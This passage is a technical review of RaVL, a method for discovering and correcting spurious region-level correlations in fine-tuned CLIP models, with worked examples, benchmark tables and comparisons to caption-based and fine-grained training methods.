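For a cluster $c$ and a class $y$, let $n^y_{\text{in}}$ be the number of images of class $y$ with at least one region in the cluster, and let $p^y_{\text{in}}$ be the model's accuracy on those images. Let $n^y_{\text{out}}$ and $p^y_{\text{out}}$ be the same quantities for images of class $y$ with no region in the cluster.

The influence score concerns errors that the cluster may have caused. RaVL considers only classes with $p^y_{\text{in}} < p^y_{\text{out}}$, where the model does worse when the feature is present. Let $E^y_c$ be the misclassified images of such a class that contain the feature. For each one, RaVL finds the region $r_i^{\max}$ that most favours the wrong class the model chose. The score is the share of these regions that belong to the cluster, whose regions form the set $R_c$:

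$$H^y_c = \frac{1}{|E^y_c|}\sum_{i \in E^y_c} \mathbf{1}[r_i^{\max} \in R_c], \qquad H_c = \max_y H^y_c$$

RaVL drops every cluster with $H_c$ below 0.25 and ranks the rest by their performance gap:

$$G^y_c = w_y\,(p^y_{\text{in}} - p^y_{\text{out}}), \qquad w_y = \frac{2\min(n^y_{\text{in}}, n^y_{\text{out}})}{n^y_{\text{in}} + n^y_{\text{out}}}, \qquad G_c = \sum_y |G^y_c|$$

The weight $w_y$ is 1 when half of the class's images contain the feature and close to 0 when nearly all or nearly none do. It lowers the rank of differences that are computed from a few images.

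Suppose the validation set has 100 butterflies and 100 beetles, and one of the clusters consists of flowers.

| Class | With flowers | Without flowers | Weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 40 images, 90% correct | 60 images, 50% correct | 0.8 | +0.32 |
| Beetle | 30 images, 40% correct | 70 images, 80% correct | 0.6 | −0.24 |

The performance gap of the flower cluster is 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56. Without the absolute values, the two effects would partly cancel, because flowers help the model with butterflies and hurt it with beetles. Only the beetles count towards the influence score. The model mistakes 18 of the 30 beetles among flowers for butterflies. If a flower is the region that most favours "butterfly" in 12 of those 18 images, the score is 12/18 = 0.67, and the cluster stays in the ranking.

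The gap alone is not enough to identify a spurious feature. For example, the model may recognise butterflies much better when their wings are open, so a cluster of open wings would have a large gap although wings are a core feature. But the wings raise accuracy on butterflies and seldom appear in pictures of beetles, so the cluster would probably have a low influence score, and RaVL would drop it. The filter is less useful for the yellow of taxis, which Yang and colleagues judged legitimate but overused. If the model mistakes other yellow cars for taxis, yellow bodywork could pass the filter, so someone still has to decide whether a highly ranked feature is spurious.

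The ranking also depends on the validation set. If 95% of the butterflies and 5% of the beetles appeared with flowers, both weights would fall to 0.1. With the same four accuracies, the total gap would be 0.08 instead of 0.56, and a less harmful cluster could rank higher. RaVL therefore works best when the validation data do not share the correlation in the training data.

### Tests with planted cues

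Such a ranking is usually impossible to check because nobody knows for certain which cues a model has learned. Varma and colleagues therefore planted cues by building 620 fine-tuning datasets in which a chosen feature accompanied a chosen class. 100 of these used small pictures of digits or clothes, and the feature was a red rectangle that appeared, for example, with the digit nine. The other 520 used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with pairs such as people and couches. The captions for the digit and clothing pictures named only the class, since real captions often omit the cue.

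They fine-tuned two CLIP models with ResNet encoders on each of these datasets three times, using different random seeds. They kept a combination of dataset and starting model only if all three runs learned the planted correlation, meaning that accuracy on the chosen class dropped by more than 10 points without the feature and accuracy on some other class dropped by more than 10 points with it. This left 654 fine-tuned models from 218 combinations, and 363 of the models were trained on COCO.

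Each method ranked regions, and Precision@10 is the percentage of its top ten that contain the planted feature. RaVL's top ten are the regions closest to the medoid of its top cluster. The comparison includes Yang and colleagues' method, which ranks features by accuracy gaps, and three methods that look for groups of misclassified images: Distilling Failures, George and Domino. Varma and colleagues adapted these three to work on regions. The columns show results for all models and for those in which both accuracy drops exceeded a higher threshold.

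| Method | Over 10 points (654 models) | Over 20 (369) | Over 30 (234) | Over 40 (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

The RaVL paper's abstract reports a 191% improvement over the closest baseline (61.8 against 21.2). That baseline is random order, because every other method did slightly worse than chance across all 654 models. The comparison with Yang and colleagues' method for the strongest correlations is more informative, where RaVL's precision was still more than twice as high.

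Distilling Failures and George fell further below chance as the correlation grew stronger, while Domino stayed about 3 to 4 points below chance. These scores may be low because all three methods look for misclassified images and so find regions without the misleading feature. For example, a model that relies on flowers to recognize butterflies fails on butterflies without flowers, so the regions typical of those failures contain no flowers.

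These tests give little evidence of how well RaVL would work with poorly cut regions. Varma and colleagues used the dataset's annotated bounding boxes for COCO, and quadrants for the digits and clothes. The comparison is fair because all methods received the same regions, but the annotated boxes already separate the person or the couch from the rest of the scene. A region proposal network might split an object, merge it with its neighbour or miss it, and the precision scores do not reflect such errors.

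Even with true boxes, results on photographs were uneven. Precision exceeded 60% for 192 of the 363 COCO models and 80% for 106 of them. Mean precision was 46.0% for COCO models that started from the smaller ResNet, so the easy-to-recognise red rectangles probably raised the overall average.

On these 171 models, Varma and colleagues also tested how much each part of the ranking contributes.

| Ranking | Over 10 points | Over 20 | Over 30 | Over 40 |
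|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without the weight $w_y$ | 21.2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 55.0 |
| Gap with the weight | 40.9 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| Gap with the weight, plus influence score | 46.0 | 54.8 | 72.4 | 83.3 |

Across all 171 models, the simple weight accounts for 19.7 of the 24.8 points of improvement, and the influence score adds the other 5.1. For the strongest correlations, the influence score adds 16.6 points. This makes sense because a model that relies heavily on a feature is more likely to make errors in which that feature is the strongest evidence for the wrong class.

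### Cues in off-the-shelf models

Varma and colleagues also applied the discovery stage to 12 existing models in which they had not planted any spurious correlations. Ten were general CLIP-type models, which classified photographs into 397 kinds of scene, with boxes supplied by a region proposal network. One of these models, CLIP ViT-B/16, was 48.2 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign with text. In other models, the top clusters included people, who raised accuracy on indoor pubs by 24.3 points, and chairs, which raised it on restaurant patios by 23.3 points.

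Some of these features are hard to call spurious. Chairs are part of what makes a place a restaurant patio, and people also use signs to recognize restaurants. The test set has only about 50 images per class, so each of these differences comes from a small sample. Varma and colleagues take the non-zero performance gaps of all 12 models as evidence that each has learned spurious correlations, but the totals add up absolute differences, which cannot cancel, so chance differences across 397 classes would give even an irrelevant cluster a positive total.

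The remaining two models were versions of PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images. They had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in 489 chest X-rays. For the version with a ResNet encoder, RaVL found a cluster of image regions showing metal clips from the patients' clothing. Accuracy on X-rays with cardiomegaly was 15.3 points higher when clips were present.

Clips have no medical connection with heart size, so they are a more convincing example of a spurious cue than the chairs, but the evidence is thin. The published accuracies imply roughly 110 cardiomegaly cases, of which the model detected only 14.0%, so the difference depends on the distribution of about 15 correct answers. The disease labels also came from another neural network, not from radiologists. If clips influenced that network too, some of the apparent effect could come from the labels.

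### Context inside a region embedding

RaVL's scores are based on the assumption that a region embedding describes what is inside the box. This is only approximately true, because the encoder combines information from different parts of the image before RoIAlign extracts the region's features. In a convolutional network, each layer mixes neighbouring cells, so after many layers a cell depends on an area much larger than its own. In a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches, each patch's representation can include information from every other patch from the first layer onward.

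In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared removing the background from the image with removing it from the encoder's features. They trained classifiers for 200 bird species on ordinary photographs and tested them on Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto new backgrounds. A segmentation network supplied masks of the birds. Some classifiers received images with the background masked out. Others received the full image, and the mask was used to remove the background cells from the encoder's final feature map. If the remaining cells contained information only about the bird, both approaches should work about equally well.

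| Encoder | No mask | Mask on the feature map | Mask on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional), frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer), frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

Masking the feature map gave most of the benefit of masking the image with the frozen convolutional network, but none with the frozen transformer. This suggests that the transformer's cells over the bird already contained much information about the background. Fine-tuning the convolutional network widened the difference between the two masks from about 2 points to almost 9, which is relevant to RaVL because it examines fine-tuned models.

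The same group found a similar difference on the ordinary two-class version of Waterbirds. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) report that a transformer's worst-group accuracy was 97.2% when true masks were applied to the image and 84.0% when they were applied to the feature map.

Information also moves from the object into the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) took ImageNet pictures with a single object marked by a box and found the patch whose embedding is most similar to that of the whole image. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, this patch lay inside the box in 53.9% of images with a ResNet encoder but only 39.8% with a transformer.

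A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the background patches score highly because they have picked up information from the object. Removing more than half of the input patches, highest-scoring first, did not reduce the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, whereas removing the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. The model could therefore classify images without the pixels in the high-scoring patches, although the embeddings of those patches resembled the embedding of the whole image. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention in a smaller transformer to nearby patches, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box more often (59.8% of images, up from 50.1%), but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

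How this leak affects RaVL depends on which information moves. The influence score is partly protected because it uses only misclassified images. If a picture of a beetle contains no butterfly, a flower region that favours "butterfly" cannot have got that signal from a butterfly elsewhere in the picture. But information about the flower may leak into a leaf or the beetle. Either region could then become the strongest evidence for "butterfly", which would lower the flower cluster's score and might make leaves look misleading.

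The tests with planted cues used only ResNet encoders, where the leak appears to be smaller. Seven of the 12 off-the-shelf models, including the one that relied on shop signs, have transformer encoders, so RaVL's precision on these seven is unknown.

Cropping the region and encoding it as a separate image would prevent the leak. *CORA* describes this as common practice, although it means running the encoder once per region instead of once per image. The crops are also unusual input for CLIP, which learned mostly from whole scenes. *CLIPSelf*, a paper on adapting CLIP to local regions, reports that CLIP's transformers generalize poorly from full images to regions. In *DeCLIP* (2025), plain CLIP classified COCO regions with a mean accuracy of 39.0%, which additional training raised to 74.3%. RaVL cannot simply use such an encoder, because the extra training could change the associations that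 RaVL is meant to find.

### Comparison with a caption-based method

A different approach is to describe each image in words and look for words that go with the model's preferences. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, apply this to image retrieval, where a VLM ranks pictures by their similarity to a query. One model writes a caption for each picture, a language model extracts objects and descriptions from it, and a clustering step merges synonyms. For each resulting term $e$, SPELUNKA compares its frequency in the top-ranked pictures with its frequency in the whole collection:

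$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The method needs no class labels, and its results are readable. For example, when a model called AIMV2 ranked a collection of face pictures for the query "person", the term "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more frequent among the top results than in the whole collection, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more frequent. Parent and colleagues checked 15 such associations in a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction.

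The captions will contain mistakes, but these need not change the direction of the result. Suppose the captioner mentions a term with probability $\alpha$ when it applies and $\beta$ when it does not. The expected difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)] = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14 points. This calculation assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If flowers appear in half of the pictures in both sets, but the captioner mentions 90% of them in the top set and 70% overall, SPELUNKA reports a false difference of 10 points. A captioner that has learned the same associations as the model under test could make this error. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring,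 but all three could share a bias.

They also compared SPELUNKA with RaVL and other methods. Each method supplied between 2 and 16 features, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) used them to predict which pictures a CLIP model would place in the top 5% for a query. Both versions of RaVL cut the pictures into quadrants. One clusters the quadrants without labels. The other also selects clusters by how well they classify sub-labels, such as rings and bracelets within jewellery, so it can run on only two of the collections. The table shows each method's AUC with 16 features (0.5 is chance).

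| Query and collection | RaVL, no labels | RaVL, sub-labels | Domino | Distilling Failures | SPELUNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery, fashion products | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Person, emotional scenes | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| TV, household photographs | 0.61 | – | 0.82 | – | 0.92 |
| Home, household photographs | 0.56 | – | 0.79 | – | 0.87 |
| Street view, household photographs | 0.77 | – | 0.84 | – | 0.92 |
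| Face, portraits | 0.67 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.97 |

Across all feature counts, RaVL outperformed SPELUNKA only once, on jewellery with two features (0.59 against 0.56), and that difference is well within the margin of error.

Varma and colleagues designed RaVL to find features that cause a classifier to make mistakes, but a ranking of jewellery pictures has no right or wrong answers. Without class labels, RaVL cannot compute its influence score or performance gap, so the unlabelled version amounts to clustering quadrants. Quadrants also suit these photographs poorly because they can cut a face or a television into four pieces.

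The task also favours SPELUNKA. The random forest has to predict the top-ranked pictures. SPELUNKA chooses terms because they are frequent among those pictures, whereas the unlabelled version of RaVL chooses its clusters without using the ranking. SPELUNKA's features are also similarities between pictures and words, and the ranking is based on pictures' similarity to a word. Distilling Failures, which also describes pictures with phrases, did best among the other methods on both collections where it could run.

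A high AUC does not show that the features are spurious either. "Bracelet" may predict a high rank for "jewellery" because a bracelet is jewellery. The comparison is therefore good evidence that captions describe a model's retrieval preferences better than clustered quadrants do, but it does not test whether captions are better at finding the causes of errors. Captions would probably work well for people on couches, but a general captioning model seems less likely to mention a metal clip in a chest X-ray, which RaVL can find without needing a name for it.

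## RaVL's region-aware loss and what it gains

RaVL's discovery stage produces a ranked list of clusters, such as the flowers that a model mistakes for evidence of a butterfly. The training stage then uses the top cluster to fine-tune a new model. Its loss moves the embeddings of flower regions away from the text "butterfly" and moves the embedding of another region in each butterfly picture towards it. Varma and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 8.2% in worst-group accuracy, which amounts to 3.1 percentage points. A much simpler method that used the same discovered regions achieved most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

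### Provisional labels for the training images

The loss depends on the class of each training image and on which of its regions are spurious, but the fine-tuning data contain only images and captions, so RaVL infers both automatically. It finds the class by searching the caption for the class names used in the validation set, so "a butterfly on a daisy" gives the label "butterfly". To label the regions, it cuts the image into candidates and assigns each one to a cluster from the discovery stage. Regions in the top-ranked cluster count as spurious, and all others count as non-spurious, including irrelevant ones such as leaves or sky.

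Both kinds of label can be wrong. A literal search for class names would miss a butterfly that the caption calls a "monarch". The region labels can be wrong in more ways. In the tests on COCO photographs, the clusters came from annotated boxes, but the training regions came from a region proposal network, which may divide the same objects differently. The precision scores for discovery also cover only the ten regions closest to the cluster's medoid, whereas the loss uses every region in the cluster, including doubtful ones at its edge.

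### The two loss terms

Let $\tilde y_i$ be the provisional class of image $i$, $K_i$ its non-spurious regions, and $Y$ the classes that occur in the batch. Let $S$ be the spurious regions of all images in the batch. With $f(r)$ for the embedding of region $r$ and $\psi(t_y)$ for the text embedding of class $y$, define

$$\sigma(r, y) = e^{\langle f(r),\, \psi(t_y)\rangle/\tau}, \qquad \sigma_{\max}(K, y) = \max_{r \in K} \sigma(r, y)$$

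The loss term $L_R$ compares different classes for the same image:

$$L_R^i = -\log \frac{\sigma_{\max}(K_i, \tilde y_i)}{\sum_{y \in Y} \sigma_{\max}(K_i, y) + P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{r \in S} \max_{y \in Y} \sigma(r, y)$$

For a butterfly image, RaVL's region-aware loss pulls the best-matching non-spurious region towards "butterfly" and pushes the non-spurious regions away from "beetle" and the other classes. The penalty $P(S)$ pushes each spurious region away from the class it is currently closest to.

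The term $L_A$ compares different regions for the same class:

$$L_A^i = -\log \frac{\sigma_{\max}(K_i, \tilde y_i)}{\sigma_{\max}(K_i, \tilde y_i) + \sum_{j:\, \tilde y_j \neq \tilde y_i} \sigma_{\max}(K_j, \tilde y_i) + \sum_{r \in S} \sigma(r, \tilde y_i)}$$

It has the same numerator, so it also pulls the butterfly region towards "butterfly". But it pushes different things away from that text: the non-spurious regions of beetle pictures and every spurious region in the batch.

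Neither term uses the fact that flowers correlate with butterflies in particular. $L_A$ pushes flowers away from every class in the batch. This does no harm if flowers are irrelevant to all the classes, but it would be too strong for a legitimate cue such as the yellow of taxis.

The full loss adds the original fine-tuning objective, which is the CLIP loss in these experiments:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{CLIP}} + (1 - \lambda)\sum_{i}\left(L_R^i + L_A^i\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

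The CLIP loss keeps whole images close to their captions, which matters because the finished model classifies whole images. It also works against the correction, because it still rewards the model for matching pictures of butterflies among flowers to captions about butterflies. It may have less influence than its weight of 0.8 suggests, because the CLIP loss is normally averaged over the batch, while the formula sums the region terms. If the code follows the formula, a batch of 128 images gives the average region loss a weight of 0.2 × 128 = 25.6, against 0.8 for the CLIP loss.

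Varma and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained only the image encoder, so the loss changes the image and region embeddings but not the class text embeddings.

### A worked value

Suppose a batch contains two classes, butterfly and beetle, and one spurious region, a flower. In one butterfly picture, the best non-spurious region has a similarity of 0.30 to "butterfly" and 0.20 to "beetle". The flower has a similarity of 0.28 to its closest class, "butterfly". At the temperature used in the experiments, $\tau = 0.07$, the three exponentials are

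$$e^{0.30/0.07} \approx 72.7, \qquad e^{0.20/0.07} \approx 17.4, \qquad e^{0.28/0.07} \approx 54.6$$

and the loss is

$$L_R = -\log\frac{72.7}{72.7 + 17.4 + 54.6} \approx 0.69$$

If training lowers the flower's similarity to 0.05, its exponential falls to 2.0 and the loss falls to 0.24. The loss would be 0.21 with no flower in the batch, so the flower now adds only about 0.03.

The derivative of $L_R$ with respect to the similarity of a wrong match is that match's share of the denominator, divided by $\tau$. With the same numbers, the flower initially accounts for 38% of the denominator and the "beetle" text for 12%, so the loss pushes the flower away about three times as hard as it pushes the butterfly region away from "beetle". $L_A$ is also 0.69 if the best region of a beetle picture has a similarity of 0.20 to "butterfly".

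Spurious regions make up even more of the denominator of $L_R$ in real batches, because each class appears there once but every spurious region adds its own exponential. With 50 flowers at 0.28 instead of one, the loss would be 3.66, and the flowers would account for 97% of the denominator. When the cue is common, much of the region loss therefore serves to push away whatever the discovery stage marked as spurious.

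### The maximum over regions

Varma and colleagues take the maximum similarity across an image's non-spurious regions because at least one of them should match the class, but the rest need not. Most regions of a butterfly picture show other things, such as leaves and trees. Suppose the butterfly has a similarity of 0.30 to its class text, a leaf 0.10 and a patch of sky 0.05. The average would be 0.15, and the easiest way to raise it might be to move leaves and sky towards "butterfly", which would create new spurious cues. The maximum is 0.30, and its gradient passes only through the butterfly region.

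This makes the loss sensitive to errors in the region labels. If the clustering misses a flower, that flower stays among the non-spurious regions. A missed flower scoring 0.28 would rank above a butterfly scoring 0.22, and the loss would then pull the flower towards "butterfly". But the loss also pushes correctly identified flowers away from "butterfly", and their embeddings are similar to those of the missed flowers, so a few misses may not matter much.

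A wrong cluster would be worse. If the discovery step ranked open wings first, the loss would push wings away from "butterfly" and use the best match among the remaining regions, which include the flowers. Training could then strengthen the spurious link between flowers and that label.

### Results against the baselines

The published results with the new loss cover only 192 of the 363 COCO models, those with a discovery precision above 60%. Of these, 106 have a precision above 80%.

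Besides whole-image accuracy, Varma and colleagues introduce region-level accuracy, the share of annotated regions that the model classifies correctly zero-shot from their embeddings. Both measures are reported overall and for the worst group. The table shows the means for the 106 models for which discovery worked best.

| Method | Image, overall | Image, worst group | Region, overall | Region, worst group |
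|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.0% | 72.9% | 47.4% |
| Upsampling | 66.7% | 37.7% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| VL-ERM | 68.7% | 30.9% | 75.9% | 50.6% |
| VL-GDRO | 68.8% | 31.1% | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.2% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 50.5% |
| RaVL | 70.2% | 40.8% | 79.5% | 58.5% |

Standard fine-tuning uses only the CLIP loss. Upsampling uses the same loss but draws images from minority groups more often. VL-ERM also upsamples, and mixes the CLIP loss with an ordinary classification loss, again with a weight of 0.8 on the CLIP loss. VL-GDRO replaces that classification loss with group DRO. The comparison's version of Yang and colleagues' method uses the CLIP loss and the two contrastive terms for images, but omits the terms for text because the text encoder is frozen.

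RaVL's headline gain of 8.2% is the relative improvement in image worst-group accuracy, from 37.7 to 40.8. Region worst-group accuracy improves by 5.7 points, or 10.8% in relative terms. RaVL also has the highest overall accuracy, so its worst-group gains were not offset by losses on other groups.

Even so, the corrected models remain poor on their worst group. Their 40.8% accuracy on that group is within the 20% to 50% that random guessing would achieve on the COCO tasks, which had between two and five classes.

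RaVL has an advantage on the region metrics because its loss trains region embeddings directly, while the baselines train only on whole images. Its higher region accuracy is evidence that the loss works as designed, but the 3.1-point gain on whole images matters more to someone who needs an image classifier.

### Differences between encoders

The average combines very different results for the two starting models, CLIP with a ResNet-50 and CLIP with the deeper ResNet-101. The next table gives image worst-group accuracy for each, first for models with discovery precision above 60% and then for those above 80%.

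| Method | ResNet-50, over 60% | ResNet-50, over 80% | ResNet-101, over 60% | ResNet-101, over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 35.8% | 36.0% | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Upsampling | 36.7% | 38.0% | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| VL-ERM | 30.0% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| VL-GDRO | 31.6% | 29.6% | 34.9% | 32.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 31.6% | 28.2% | 34.8% | 32.4% |
| RaVL | 36.9% | 38.6% | 40.4% | 42.2% |

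With the ResNet-50 and the looser cut, RaVL beat upsampling by 0.2 points and standard fine-tuning by only 1.1. The three more elaborate baselines did worse than standard fine-tuning on this encoder. With the ResNet-101, every method improved on standard fine-tuning, and RaVL beat upsampling by 2.0 points at the looser cut and 4.7 at the stricter one.

Varma and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these means. With three random seeds per dataset, the 106 models may come from as few as 36 combinations of dataset and starting model, so a lead of 0.2 points could easily be noise. The 4.7-point difference is more convincing, though it too would be easier to judge with an interval.

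### Strength of the learned correlation

A loss that removes a cue should help most where the model relies on it most. To test this, Varma and colleagues split the results for the 106 models by how strongly the original model had learned the planted correlation. The thresholds are the drops in accuracy caused by the cue, as in the discovery tests, and the figures are image worst-group accuracies.

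| Encoder and method | Over 10 points | Over 20 | Over 30 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard fine-tuning | 36.0% | 29.0% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| ResNet-50, upsampling | 38.0% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50, RaVL | 38.6% | 35.3% | 41.0% | 38.0% |
| *RaVL's lead over upsampling* | *0.6* | *7.6* | *7.6* | *4.6* |
| ResNet-101, standard fine-tuning | 27.6% | 26.4% | 17.3% | – |
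| ResNet-101, upsampling | 37.5% | 36.0% | 25.6% | – |
| ResNet-101, RaVL | 42.2% | 39.7% | 28.8% | – |
| *RaVL's lead over upsampling* | *4.7* | *3.7* | *3.2* | – |

The expectation holds with the ResNet-50. The lead over upsampling rises from 0.6 to 7.6 points once the weakest correlations are excluded, then falls to 4.6. The lead over standard fine-tuning rises steadily from 2.6 to 12.0 points. The average gain with this encoder therefore seems to be small because it includes models that had learned only a weak correlation.

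With the ResNet-101, RaVL's lead shrinks as the correlation grows stronger, from 4.7 to 3.2 points over upsampling and from 14.6 to 11.5 over standard fine-tuning. This is possibly because the strongest correlations were harder for any method to undo in this network, since all accuracies are low in the "over 30" column. Each successive column also contains fewer models, and the paper doesn't give the counts. The results for the other encoder support the claim that RaVL's advantage grows with the correlation, but the ResNet-101 results contradict it.

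### Finding the region and using the loss

Upsampling is the most informative baseline because it used the same information as RaVL. Its group labels came from RaVL's discovery stage and recorded each image's class, taken from the caption, and whether the image contained a region from the top cluster. VL-ERM and VL-GDRO also used these labels. Standard fine-tuning was the only baseline that didn't use the discovered regions.

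On the 106 models where its discovery step worked best, RaVL improved worst-group accuracy by 9.8 points over standard fine-tuning. Upsampling, with no change to the loss, improved it by 6.7 points. Over all 192 models, the gains were 7.7 points for RaVL and 6.4 for upsampling. So once RaVL has found the misleading region, sampling the right images more often gives most of the benefit. This fits the earlier finding that simple balancing does nearly as well as more complex image-level methods when the groups are known.

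The published means also make it possible to calculate how the loss performed when discovery was only moderately good. The 192 models include the 106, which leaves 86 with a precision above 60% but not above 80%. For image worst-group accuracy, their means are

$$\text{RaVL: } \frac{192 \times 39.1 - 106 \times 40.8}{86} \approx 37.0, \qquad \text{upsampling: } \frac{192 \times 37.8 - 106 \times 37.7}{86} \approx 37.9$$

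In this middle band, the region-aware loss did about 0.9 points worse than upsampling on whole images, and rounding in the published figures cannot explain the difference. RaVL kept its lead on regions, with 56.9% for the worst group against 51.5%. The models had become better at recognising parts of images, but this did not make them better at classifying whole images.

The region-aware loss plausibly has this dependence on discovery because it puts so much weight on the marked regions. If a fifth or more of them are wrong, upsampling draws some of the wrong images more often, whereas the region-aware loss pushes regions away from classes they may belong to. Poor labels also hurt image-level methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods using true group labels and labels from SpRAy, which groups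 images by clustering heatmaps. Accuracies were generally lower with the SpRAy labels. In some cases they were higher, probably because the validation sets contained only two images per minority group, too few to choose reliably between models.

The 3.1 points that remain after upsampling don't isolate the effect of the loss either, because RaVL's training differs from upsampling in three ways. It uses class names taken from captions as a direct training target, trains on regions as well as whole images, and pushes spurious regions away. Class names alone are an unlikely explanation, since VL-ERM adds them to upsampling and still scores 9.9 points below RaVL. No experiment separates the effects of the other two.

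Varma and colleagues ran an ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) only for cluster ranking. They did not train a model without $P(S)$, with only $L_R$ or only $L_A$, with an average in place of the maximum, or with a different $\lambda$. They also report no results for combining upsampling with the region-aware loss, although the formulas allow it and the combination might well work better than either method alone.

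The most useful missing control is a version of RaVL in which $S$ is empty, so that all regions, including flowers, count as non-spurious. Training would still match regions to class names but would not use the discovered cue. Any advantage of the full method over this version would be due to its treatment of spurious regions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) includes a similar control for a different method, which trains an encoder on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The control model was trained on the same images with the same computing budget, but with an ordinary classification loss. It was less robust than the full method on Waterbirds, so the images alone did not explain the gain.

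### Origins in fine-grained training

With an empty $S$, RaVL would closely resemble earlier methods for teaching vision-language models about parts of images. Nothing in CLIP's training indicates which part of an image a word refers to, and these methods address that weakness rather than spurious cues as such. *RegionCLIP* measured the effect and found that CLIP correctly classified 60% of whole ImageNet images but only 19% of objects in ground-truth boxes from LVIS, a detection dataset with a similar number of classes.

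Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *FILIP*, replaced the single similarity between an image and a text with many local ones. For an image with $n$ patch embeddings $a_k$ and a text with $m$ word embeddings $b_l$, they compute

$$s_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{l}\, \langle a_k, b_l\rangle, \qquad s_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \max_{k}\, \langle a_k, b_l\rangle$$

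Each patch is matched with its most similar word, and each word with its most similar patch. If the text had only one embedding, $s_{\text{text}}$ would be the highest similarity between that embedding and any patch, which is the quantity inside RaVL's $\sigma_{\max}$. The averaging over patches in $s_{\text{image}}$ has no counterpart in RaVL. This averaging encourages even a patch of sky to match some word in the caption, whereas RaVL doesn't require irrelevant regions to match anything.

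FILIP averaged 70.9% in zero-shot classification on 12 datasets, against 65.3% for a CLIP model with a transformer of the same size. The two models were trained on different data, so the local similarities may not account for the whole difference.

*RegionCLIP* trains on explicit pairs of regions and texts. An existing CLIP model compares each proposed region with a large list of concepts and assigns it the closest one, $l_m$. The new encoder then minimises

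$$L_{\text{region}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{S(v_i, l_m)/\tau}}{e^{S(v_i, l_m)/\tau} + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} e^{S(v_i, l_k)/\tau}}$$

where $v_i$ is the region embedding, $S$ is cosine similarity, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the concepts matched to other regions in the batch but not to this one. Two further terms make the new encoder imitate the old model's probabilities and match whole images to captions.

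Labeling regions with the old model would be risky if that model has learned a spurious correlation. If it mistakes flowers for butterflies, it will label flower regions "butterfly", and the new encoder will learn the same mistake. RaVL avoids this by taking class names from captions and using the old model's region embeddings only to group similar regions.

The closest earlier work is *ViLLA* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2023), which shares several researchers with RaVL. It studies texts that describe many things at once, such as a radiologist's report on an X-ray. The researchers built artificial images from digits and shapes and raised the average number of matching region-attribute pairs from 5.0 to 29.4 per image, while keeping the total number of attributes fixed. When they fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP model on the denser images, its precision at retrieving the region that fits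 a text dropped by 32.4 points.

ViLLA first learns which region each attribute belongs to. For an attribute $k$ in the text of image $i$, with attribute embedding $h^k$, region embeddings $e_i$ and a small trainable network $P_k$ for that attribute, the loss is

$$L_k^i = -\log \frac{\sigma_{\max}(P_k(e_i), h^k)}{\sigma_{\max}(P_k(e_i), h^k) + \sum_{j:\, k \notin t_j} \sigma_{\max}(P_k(e_j), h^k)}$$

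where the last sum runs over images whose text $t_j$ does not mention the attribute, and $\sigma_{\max}$ compares embeddings directly. Apart from the network $P_k$, this is RaVL's $L_A$ without the sum over spurious regions. The reason for the maximum is the same too: if a text mentions an attribute, ViLLA assumes that at least one region shows it.

ViLLA's second stage trains a VLM on the resulting pairs. On COCO, the models had to name objects in given boxes and were scored by average precision. ViLLA scored 66.4, compared with 62.8 for RegionCLIP trained on the same data and 58.3 for plain CLIP. In a retrieval test on chest X-rays, ViLLA's accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 52.1% for the best earlier model.

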